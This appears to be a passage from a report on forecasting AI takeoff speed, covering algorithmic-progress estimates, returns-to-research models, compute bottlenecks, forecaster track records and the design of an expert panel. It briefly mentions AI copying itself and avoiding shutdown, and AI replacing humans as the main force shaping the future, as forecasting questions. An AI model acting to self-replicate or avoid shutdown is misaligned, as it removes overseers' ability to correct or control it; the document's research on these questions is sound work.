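Software progress, which researchers often call algorithmic progress, means reaching the same level of ability with less computing power, through better algorithms or better training data. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold every year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

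Other sources gave similar figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares Ho's estimate (a halving time of 8 months) with a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (6 months), and an estimate of about threefold a year based on falling prices (7½ months). But the agreement may be partly a coincidence, since the figures come from different kinds of evidence, and later estimates vary much more.

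In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho explains the two usual methods of estimating software progress. One is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less computing power, and draw a line through them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used this method. The other is to assume a formula that links ability, computing power and time, and fit it to all the models at once, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) did.

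Estimating software progress from a few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the computing power. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 244 million-fold (5¹²) a year. A formula avoids such extremes, but only by making assumptions that may be false. Ho's 2024 formula, for example, assumes all companies have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, has argued that this could bias the result a lot in either direction.

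A third method is to run experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main inventions of the period and measured how much computing power each invention saved. Most saved less than half the computing power. The big exception was the switch from LSTMs, the leading language models until about 2017, to Transformers, the design behind today's models.

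The size of that gain depended on how much computing power the model used. In the experiments, a Transformer needed about an eighth as much computing power as an LSTM to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023 and estimated a 352-fold reduction. Multiplying by 3.7 for a better balance between model size and training data, and by 2.6 for everything else, gives a total reduction of roughly 3,400-fold.

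This accounts for much of Ho's 22,000-fold gain, but it relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest models tested had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while notable models in 2023 often had billions. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also gives a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the figure in the latest version of the paper. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that algorithms improve only about 1.6-fold a year if data and model size stay the same.

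| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms alone, with fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, 2012 to 2023, at the computing power typical of notable models | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Main training run, 2012 to 2023 | About 3-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly the main training run | About 6-fold |
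| Ho's 2026 best guess | All training, including data and post-training | 10-fold (80% range 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The estimates differ partly because they include different things, and better data may explain much of the difference between 1.6 and 10. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, which was trained this way, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of the computing power. Methods like this help a developer catch up with less computing power, but they help less in building the best model in the world, because there is no better model to copy.

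Gundlach and colleagues found a deeper problem with the unit: measured progress depends on the model used for comparison. Suppose a company keeps the same modern design for several years and trains larger models each year. Compared with an LSTM of equal performance, the models become about 63% more efficient every year, because LSTMs fall further behind as computing power grows. The same models are always twice as efficient as a plain Transformer, so that comparison shows no progress.

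This makes effective compute a risky unit for an elicitation. Two experts could agree about every model a company will train and still give different answers because one is thinking of an LSTM and the other of a Transformer. Food safety experts don't have this problem when they estimate how many beef samples contain salmonella.

### When the product does the research

Cheaper solar panels sell better, which gives factories more practice at making them. Unlike solar panels, AI systems can design their successors. Other technologies have had weaker versions of this feedback loop, such as computer chips that run the software for designing new chips. If AI systems did all the work of improving AI software, the loop would be much stronger, and a simple model shows why this makes progress so hard to forecast.

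Let A be software efficiency and E be research effort. The growth rate of A is then

growth rate = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort doubles the growth rate. A lower value means that extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, doubling software efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort can achieve.

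As long as people do the research, software efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if research effort keeps rising, because the problems get harder. At that steady rate, each doubling of effort brings λ/β doublings of efficiency. Economists call this ratio the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

Suppose that AI takes over all the research and the amount of computing power stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^λ × A^(−β), or A^(λ−β). As software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, which means r is above 1, and falls if r is below 1.

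With β = 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1−λ) times as long as the one before. The table gives total times as multiples of the time the first doubling takes.

| λ (equal to r when β = 1) | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 20 | 101 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times as long | 14 | 42 |
| 1.0 | Same length | 10 | 20 |
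| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | 7.5 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 | 7.2 |

Chan and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 4.5 months. From that starting point, ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, would take just over two years if λ is 1.2 and more than seven and a half years if it is 0.8. Twenty doublings would take less than three years and about 38 years respectively. Software may well be able to improve that much. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits, and six factors of ten is about twenty doublings.

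An error of the same size matters much less for energy costs. Someone who thinks a battery's cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production, when it really falls by 24%, will predict that a $100 battery will cost $33 after five doublings instead of $25. They will still be right that batteries will get steadily cheaper. In the AI model, an error of a fifth in λ can turn a process that speeds up into one that slows down.

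If uplift doubles whenever software efficiency does, Ana's factor of 0.7 corresponds to an r of about 1.5 (with β = 1), and Ben's factor of 1.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.74. They could agree on everything else about AI.

Knowing the correct value of r, the ratio of λ to β, wouldn't be enough to forecast takeoff speed. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but the pace depends on the difference between λ and β. With r at 1.2, ten doublings take 5.8 times as long as the first if λ is 1.2 and β is 1, but 7.5 times as long if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. While people do the research and their effort grows steadily, both pairs of exponents predict the same growth, so even years of data from such a period can't show which pair is correct.

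### What is the value of r?

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning by comparing software progress with the number of published papers, used as a measure of research effort. The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models was about 1.1 to 3.2, while the intervals for the other two fields included values well below 1.

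Chan and colleagues averaged these results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. This calculation doesn't account for any shortage of computing power or data.

Counting papers on language models is a crude measure of research effort because it misses useful work from other fields. Language models use residual connections, for example, which came from computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power since late 2022. Software efficiency had grown about threefold a year (a rate of about 1.1 in natural logarithms), and research inputs had grown slightly faster, at about 1.15. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of just under 1.

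Cunningham and colleagues also estimate r at about 1, because they assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. The estimate depends heavily on the measure of software progress. If effort triples and efficiency grows tenfold, as Ho guesses, r is ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. If efficiency grows only 1.6-fold, r is 0.43. Whether automated research would accelerate therefore depends on which measure is right.

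The assumption that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort is also uncertain. Better software often gives a company more capable AI systems rather than more of them, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a more capable system is worth. Cunningham and colleagues approach this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the process sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, or add roughly 15% more effort per point.

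Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI had made Anthropic's research four times as productive over that period, as its engineers reported of their own work, the gain would be only about 9% per point. They conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, though they think the effect of each point is growing. If r is 2.1, however, 9% per point would be more than enough for progress to accelerate by itself. It is also possible that r is 2.1 and the engineers' reports are too high.

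Estimates of r have known biases in both directions. Past software progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly, and some of it may have depended on that growth, so r could be lower when computing power is fixed. Most estimates also leave out improvements in post-training, so r could be higher than they suggest. Economists built the formula for whole economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it on a research workforce that grows a hundredfold in a year or two.

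If a panel narrowed r to between 0.8 and 1.2, its estimate would be far more precise than any of these, but it still wouldn't show whether the feedback loop speeds up or fades.

### Would computing power or retraining hold it back?

AI researchers need ideas and also computing power for experiments, so a million more of them might achieve little if they all have to wait for the same chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate that experiments account for about two-thirds of what research inputs contribute. If so, doubling the number of AI researchers on a fixed amount of computing power raises research effort by only about a quarter. They calculate that this divides r by three, which brings all their central estimates of r below 1.

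That calculation assumes a particular balance between researchers and computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily one can replace the other, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that the two are good substitutes. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, and any value above 1 would allow an intelligence explosion.

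They then changed one assumption: what counts is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. Those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive compared with researchers' pay, even though computing power became cheaper. The companies kept paying for experiments anyway, which suggests that people can't replace them. On this assumption the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

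The same 27 data points therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third as large as the computing power used for training. Epoch AI has since estimated, using a different definition, that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't matter much if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

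Even a real bottleneck may leave room for a very fast takeoff. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which unlimited AI researchers with fixed computing power could speed up software progress by a factor of about 30 at most, if a parameter called ρ is −0.2. When researchers and computing power have equal weight in the formula, the limit is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 for a ρ of −0.2, 1,024 for −0.1, and 4 for −0.5. Here too, the result could be a modest speedup or decades of progress in a year, depending on a number that people can only guess.

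Gundlach's experiments point to a different limit. If new algorithms mostly help very large models, AI researchers will need ever larger training runs to benefit from their own discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues suggest why this might not hold. Researchers have looked for methods that work well on large models because they expected to have more computing power every year. AI researchers with fixed computing power might instead look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

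Each new generation of AI also takes time to train. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the generation time. In the simple model, software improves continuously, so if λ is 1.2, efficiency becomes infinite within three years. Ord shows that this can't happen unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. With a fixed generation time, progress could still be faster than exponential, but it would come in steps.

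The delay could matter early. With λ at 1.2 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, every doubling from the fourth onwards takes less than three months, which is about how long a large training run lasts today. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, replies that more efficient algorithms also shorten training runs and experiments. That is true when a company trains a model of the same ability, but if it uses the gain to train a better model, the run takes as long as before. Companies can also improve a finished model through post-training, without waiting for a new one.

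Some work may be hard to divide up. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises, argues that progress may depend on how well millions of AI researchers can split up a project and combine the results. Fast progress may also stop early. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need almost no computing power, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and in its early months it could look like the beginning of an intelligence explosion.

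Forecasters who know all these arguments still disagree. Eth and Davidson argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ho guesses that computing power will be a strong bottleneck, but still gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research would bring five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

### Where software is easier to judge

AI researchers can train a small model in hours or days and see what happens, but volcanologists can't set off an eruption to test a panel, and energy analysts can't rerun the 2010s with a different policy. This gives software an advantage for expert elicitation, because analysts can write many seed questions and get clear answers quickly, while studies using the classical model often have only ten.

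Gundlach's experiments show how informative such questions could be. Each invention they tested saved some computing power, and multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, but combining the inventions in one model produced a 7.9-fold gain. An expert who had expected roughly that result would have shown some understanding of how software improvements interact, which matters more for takeoff than knowing when a company will release its next model.

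Experiments can also directly test how well AI does research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but spending more than a few thousand dollars per run achieved little more. People kept finding improvements for around $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. Analysts could repeat this test with every new model and ask experts to predict the result. The test measures almost exactly what Ana and Ben disagree about, which is whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder.

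Some trends behind AI progress have also been steadier than one might expect from the disputes about software. The computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of computing power, over many orders of magnitude. Even software progress looks fairly clear when researchers measure it against a fixed level of performance. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. These trends give experts a good basis for forecasting the next year or two, at least while people still direct the research.

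Small experiments are less useful if results change with size. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale" but fail in large models. The Transformer's advantage, by contrast, was modest in small models and very large in big ones. An expert who predicts small training runs well and must then judge large ones is in much the same position as the Dutch panel that knew about 2-metre floods and had to judge 3.5-metre ones. But an AI company with enough computing power can run some of the larger tests and find out whether the small ones were misleading.

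## Does a good short-run record tell us whom to believe about takeoff?

Nobody can score takeoff forecasts yet, but researchers can check whether people who do well on short-run questions tend to agree about the long run. If nearly all the most accurate short-run forecasters expected a fast takeoff, that would be some reason to expect one too.

### Do accurate forecasters lean one way?

The largest check comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, then compared the groups' estimates of risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

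Those estimates concerned catastrophe, not takeoff speed. The two are related because a fast takeoff would leave less time to notice and fix problems, but a person can expect a fast takeoff and still think the risk is low.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. This helps explain the missing correlation. If worried and unworried people give similar answers about 2024, they will get similar scores, regardless of who is right about 2100.

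Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that supports their views when there is less risk of an embarrassing result. The most worried participants overestimated how worried the others were, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, the two sides may have different theories of AI whose predictions differ only later, just as Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecasts until production speeds up.

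The AI Digest survey allows a similar check on timelines. Epoch AI reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 averaged −0.014 for their forecasts on the five tests of AI ability, while those who expected it later averaged 0.059. Higher is better, and the survey's leaderboard runs from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny. If the two groups were equally good at forecasting, a gap at least this large would appear 39% of the time.

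Part of the reason is that the median forecasts were so close. If one group had predicted 36% on FrontierMath and the other 45%, both would have missed the actual result of 40.7% by about the same amount. A question only separates two groups if the result is much closer to one group's forecast than to the other's. The groups also had fairly similar timelines. Nine in ten participants expected human-level AI by 2040, so most of those with "long" timelines expected it in the 2030s.

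Two forecasters could also predict every test score perfectly and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently. Epoch AI's example is Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. One of their main disagreements is about how strongly test scores indicate progress towards AGI.

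Parry and colleagues made a similar comparison for biological risk. The 15 forecasters who had best predicted the results of the laboratory trial with novices gave a median chance of 0.18% that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for all 77 forecasters. The difference is small given that individual answers varied by factors of hundreds.

METR's pilot comes closest to the subject of takeoff, because it compared participants' forecasts of acceleration with their accuracy on general-knowledge questions. But with only 18 participants, a correlation has to be at least about 0.47 to be statistically significant, so the pilot could only have detected a very strong relationship.

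### What the missing correlation means

If accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold the same mixture of views, giving more weight to the accurate ones won't move the combined forecast towards either side. This doesn't mean forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions.

Suppose eight people estimate the chance that AI progress will triple in speed. Four have good records, and they say 35%, 40%, 40% and 45%. The four with poor records say 5%, 10%, 70% and 75%. Both groups average 40%, so there is no correlation between record and forecast. But if events like this happen 40% of the time, the first group can expect an average Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.35, where lower is better. The skilled forecasters do better because they avoid extremes, which the correlation misses because it only measures whether people with better records tend to give higher or lower forecasts.

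In Parry and colleagues' results, the 15 most accurate forecasters agreed with each other somewhat more than the whole group did, though 15 people are too few to be sure. The middle half of all the forecasters' answers on the disease outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Among the 15 most accurate, it ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of about 73.

The tournament could also have missed a modest correlation. With 169 participants, a correlation smaller than about 0.15 in either direction is not statistically significant. Accuracy on 38 questions is an imperfect measure of skill, which makes any correlation look weaker. If luck caused half of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and views on risk would appear as about 0.14, just below that threshold.

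Much older forecasts give more direct evidence of whether short-run skill lasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on subjects where specialists had no advantage in short-run forecasts.

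This suggests that a short-run advantage can reflect knowledge that stays useful for longer. But the study compared groups, so it can't show that the best individuals stayed the best. The researchers also deliberately chose things that change slowly, unlike Ana's takeoff, in which each doubling would be quicker than the last.

### Would any question about 2030 settle it?

A better set of short-run questions might separate the two sides. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute gave 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, eight weeks to search for such questions. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

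One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. In a typical pair, the worried member put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 about 22.7 percentage points higher than the sceptic did. By their own estimates, learning the answer would shrink that gap by roughly 5% on average, to about 21.5 points.

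The organizers chose these participants because they disagreed strongly, so their dispute may be harder to settle than most. The figure also measures only how much the participants expected to change their own minds. Someone with no prior commitment might learn more from the answer than they would.

Part of the dispute resembles the one between Ana and Ben. Both groups thought that AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields would probably exist by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the worried group's was 2045. Some of that 405-year gap may come from different expectations about when in this century powerful AI will arrive. Most of it must come from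 disagreement about what happens afterwards, which no question about 2030 tests.

Each side can usually explain new evidence in a way that fits its own view, as Newman and colleagues report from the July 2025 workshop in Georgetown. For example, AI models were then bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the problem would soon disappear.

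Scores on OSWorld, the test of simple computer tasks, did rise quickly that year. This seems to support the second group, although AI can do much of that test without using a mouse. The first group can still reply that AI has been mastering tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check, and that research will stall on the others. Someone who expects AI to overcome every bottleneck could be right for years and then wrong about the most important one.

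### How strong is the evidence from 2022?

The experts predicted the tournament's four AI outcomes better than the superforecasters did. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability the experts gave to what happened divided by the probability the superforecasters gave to it, was 2.3 for the MATH score, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad gold medal.

If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios could be multiplied:

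2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who started out 50% sure that the experts understood AI better than the other group should then be about 98% sure.

But the four outcomes had a common cause: language models improved faster than most people expected. In the extreme case, the tournament recorded one surprise four times. The evidence is then worth one typical ratio, about 3 to 1, and the same person should be only 75% sure. If the four results are worth two independent ones, the ratio is about 8 to 1.

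The truth is probably nearer to 3 than to 65. Rethink Priorities notes that long-range forecasts often share sources of error. For example, the pandemic would have affected many predictions made in 2015 on all sorts of subjects.

Even the lower figure is only an illustration because it treats each group as one forecaster. Suppose half of a group gives each of four outcomes a 40% chance and the other half gives each 2%. The group's average for each outcome is 21%, and multiplying the four averages gives a 0.19% chance of all four. But multiplying each member's own forecasts gives 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, for the optimistic half and almost zero for the other half, so the average across members is 1.3%, more than six times as high. A proper calculation would need each person's forecasts.

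For takeoff, the choice between odds of 65 to 1 and 3 to 1 may hardly matter. Suppose Ana had been one of the experts and Ben one of the superforecasters. Suppose also that whichever group understood AI better in 2022 has a 60% chance of being right about takeoff, and the other has a 40% chance. If the odds are 65 to 1 that the experts understood AI better, the chance that Ana is right is 0.985 × 60% + 0.015 × 40%, or just under 60%. If the odds are 3 to 1, it is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Even certainty that the experts understood AI better would raise it only to 60%. More test scores would not raise this limit, because they would not strengthen the link between predicting test scores and predicting takeoff.

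### Different seed questions, different weights

The experts' advantage disappears if the seed questions change. The superforecasters were more accurate on the cost of hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The following table applies each result to the median forecasts from METR's pilot, in which the experts gave AI progress a 20% chance of tripling in speed before 2029 and the superforecasters gave it 8%.

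| Seed questions | Weight of experts to superforecasters | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI outcomes, treated as independent | 65 to 1 | 19.8% |
| Four AI outcomes, treated as one surprise | 3 to 1 | 17% |
| All 38 questions | 1 to 1 | 14% |
| Climate technology | 1 to 3 | 11% |

The last ratio is an assumption, because median forecasts alone aren't enough to calculate one. The pilot also had different participants from the tournament. Still, the choice of seed questions nearly doubles the answer.

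Even if we judge forecasters only on questions about AI, the choice of questions affects who does well. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters underestimated progress on tests of AI ability, but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of relevant publications. Someone who expected everything in AI to move quickly would have done well on the first kind of question and badly on the others.

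An analyst could defend using either kind of forecasting record as a guide to takeoff. If better algorithms are enough for progress to accelerate, forecasts of test scores seem more relevant. If AI researchers would soon run short of chips for their experiments, forecasts of computing power matter more. Takeoff forecasters disagree about whether computing power will be a bottleneck, so the weight an analyst gives each record depends partly on what they already believe about takeoff.

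People can also easily choose seed questions after they know the answers. Supporters of the experts can cite the Olympiad, and supporters of the superforecasters can cite the laboratory trial, where superforecasters came closest to the novices' true success rates. Either example is weak evidence if it was chosen for its result.

The groups' views have also changed since 2022, and on at least one question it no longer matters much which group one trusts. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans is at level 10. On average, experts gave level 10 an 11% chance and superforecasters gave it 8.5%, and the two groups were even closer on levels 8 and 9. Weighting the groups equally gives 9.75% for level 10, and weighting them 65 to 1 in favour of the experts would raise that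 only to about 11%.

### Insiders or outsiders?

We could also choose whom to believe by their professional position. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* looks at five types of expert and concludes that each group has different weaknesses and that none of their forecasts seem especially reliable. For takeoff, the main choice is between people inside the leading AI companies and people outside them.

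Insiders know more than outsiders about what is happening now. Newman and colleagues say that company researchers see the automation of AI research up close and often work with new models before the public sees them. Outsiders must forecast without the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. By Benjamin Todd's count, company leaders have also made smaller errors than superforecasters in predicting recent progress.

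But insiders may misread what they see. The programmers in METR's study thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, and Newman and colleagues warn that researchers' impressions sometimes mislead. Even an accurate view of today's research doesn't show whether ideas will get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and nobody inside a company has seen what happens after full automation.

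A thousand employees who agree may also provide much less evidence than a thousand separate opinions. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for both worried and sceptical people, one of the most informative things to learn would be whether their peers had changed their minds. That is reasonable if the peers have noticed something new, but their agreement adds little if they are mostly following each other. This applies to outsiders too, but people who share an office and an employer probably have more evidence and assumptions in common.

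Outsiders have less to gain from forecasting rapid progress, and they tend to start with base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. Most technologies improve at a fairly steady pace, so a sudden acceleration should start with a low probability. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project reasoned similarly, and they also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. This distrust has some basis, because if an argument has five steps and each is 80% likely to be right given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are right is only 33%.

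It is hard to decide which cases are similar. The worried participants took their base rate from the history of species, pointing out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. The history of technology suggests a very different starting point, and neither history includes a product that takes over its own development.

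Short-run records may also make people who rarely expect change look like better forecasters than they are. Suppose a drastic change has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 2% every year while another says 0%. Their expected Brier scores are nearly identical, at 0.0196 and 0.02. After ten years, there is still an 82% chance that the change has not happened and the second forecaster has the better record. Over 30 years, though, the change has a 45% chance of happening, and the second forecaster would have ruled it out.

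Many of the tournament's resolved questions were of this kind. Superforecasters don't usually say 0%, and they are good partly because they can tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance. But they earned their reputation on questions that seldom involved a process that might speed itself up.

Insiders are more reliable on questions about the present, such as how much of a company's research AI now does. We have the strongest reason to trust outsiders when insiders have a motive to exaggerate and outsiders can check their claims against public results. Neither advantage extends very far into a takeoff, because today's internal data will be out of date and there will be no close precedent from which to estimate a base rate.

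### How many would look prescient by luck?

After a surprising development, people naturally look for someone who predicted it. With enough forecasters, there will nearly always be someone.

Luck alone produces far more impressive forecasting records when the questions are related than when they are independent. The AI Digest survey had 421 participants and seven numerical questions. Suppose nobody had any skill, and each person had an even chance of landing on the better side of the median on each question. If the questions were independent, about three people (421/2⁷) would land on the better side all seven times. If one development decided all seven questions, about 210 people would.

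The rankings in the real survey weren't pure luck. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. But these two results don't show how people with strong reputations did in general, because anyone scanning a leaderboard for familiar names will notice those near the top first.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in late 2025 a quarter of the superforecasters on its panel predicted that AI would score at least 60% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. The median expert expected 33%. If the score passes 60% early, around 15 of the panel's 60 superforecasters will look far-sighted, but while some of them will have understood why AI was improving, others may just have been optimistic.

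A rough calculation shows how strongly one correct prediction indicates insight. Suppose 20 of 1,000 forecasters have real insight into AI. Each of the 20 has a 60% chance of getting a difficult five-year prediction right, and everyone else has a 5% chance.

| | With real insight | Without it | Share of successful forecasters with insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 980 | |
| Right once | 12 | 49 | 20% |
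| Right twice | 7.2 | 2.45 | 75% |

Only one in five people with one successful prediction has real insight, compared with three in four of those with two. The second success is this informative only if it tests something new. Anyone who predicted in 2022 that language models would improve quickly was likely to be right about both MATH and MMLU, so being right about the second adds little evidence of insight.

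Public attention makes this worse because people repeat successful predictions and forget failures. Elon Musk wrongly predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025. Demis Hassabis's prediction about a Millennium Prize problem was much closer. OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about two months after the latest date Hassabis had suggested. Anyone who remembers only the second prediction will think company leaders are better forecasters than they are. To learn how good they are, we would need every dated prediction they made, including the forgotten ones.

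## How could a panel on takeoff speed be designed and weighted?

A standing panel avoids the problem of forgotten predictions because its organisers write the questions in advance and keep every answer. No published study appears to have used the classical model to forecast takeoff speed. Performance weighting is standard practice in several high-stakes fields, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), but work on AI risk is most developed for cyberattacks, as in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). The pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute came closest to a takeoff panel, but it had only 18 participants and tested them on general knowledge.

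A workable panel might have about 30 members, including AI company staff, academics and superforecasters. They would answer about 20 seed questions a year, which was enough in Cooke's simulations to spot a severely overconfident expert.

The target question could be how many times faster AI progress will be in the two years after AI takes over AI research than it was from 2018 to 2024. Each expert would give the classical model's three percentiles. The share of an expert's distribution above 3 is that expert's probability that progress will be at least three times as fast. Because the two years start at the takeover, the answer does not include a forecast of when the takeover will happen. The organisers would have to define the takeover precisely, for example as the date when an independent assessor finds that AI does 95% of a leading company's research work without help.

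### Breaking the target into parts

Nobody can check the target for years, but it depends on quantities that researchers can measure now. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and of its effects. They include trials that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks, the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score, and the share of research spending that goes on computing power instead of staff. The organisers could take seed questions from four areas.

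| Quantity | What a seed question could measure within a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift | Time that engineers take over the same tasks with and without AI | People may refuse to work without AI |
| Share of research tasks automated | Success rate of a company's agents on tasks of a given length | Researchers change what they delegate |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Small models may mislead about large ones |
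| Returns to research | Extra improvement from doubling an agent's budget | One project is not the whole field |

On the share of tasks automated, the organisers could ask the panel what success rate OpenAI will report for its agents for October 2027 on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The rate for October 2026 was 35%. The organisers would score forecasts against the first figure OpenAI publishes for October 2027, and cancel the question if the company changes its method or publishes nothing by the end of 2027.

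For algorithmic efficiency, the organisers could ask how much computing power it will take a year from now to train a small language model to a given score on a test, as a percentage of what it takes today. They would fix the test, score, training data and type of chip beforehand. Anyone could submit training code, and the organisers would run the best entry three times and take the middle result.

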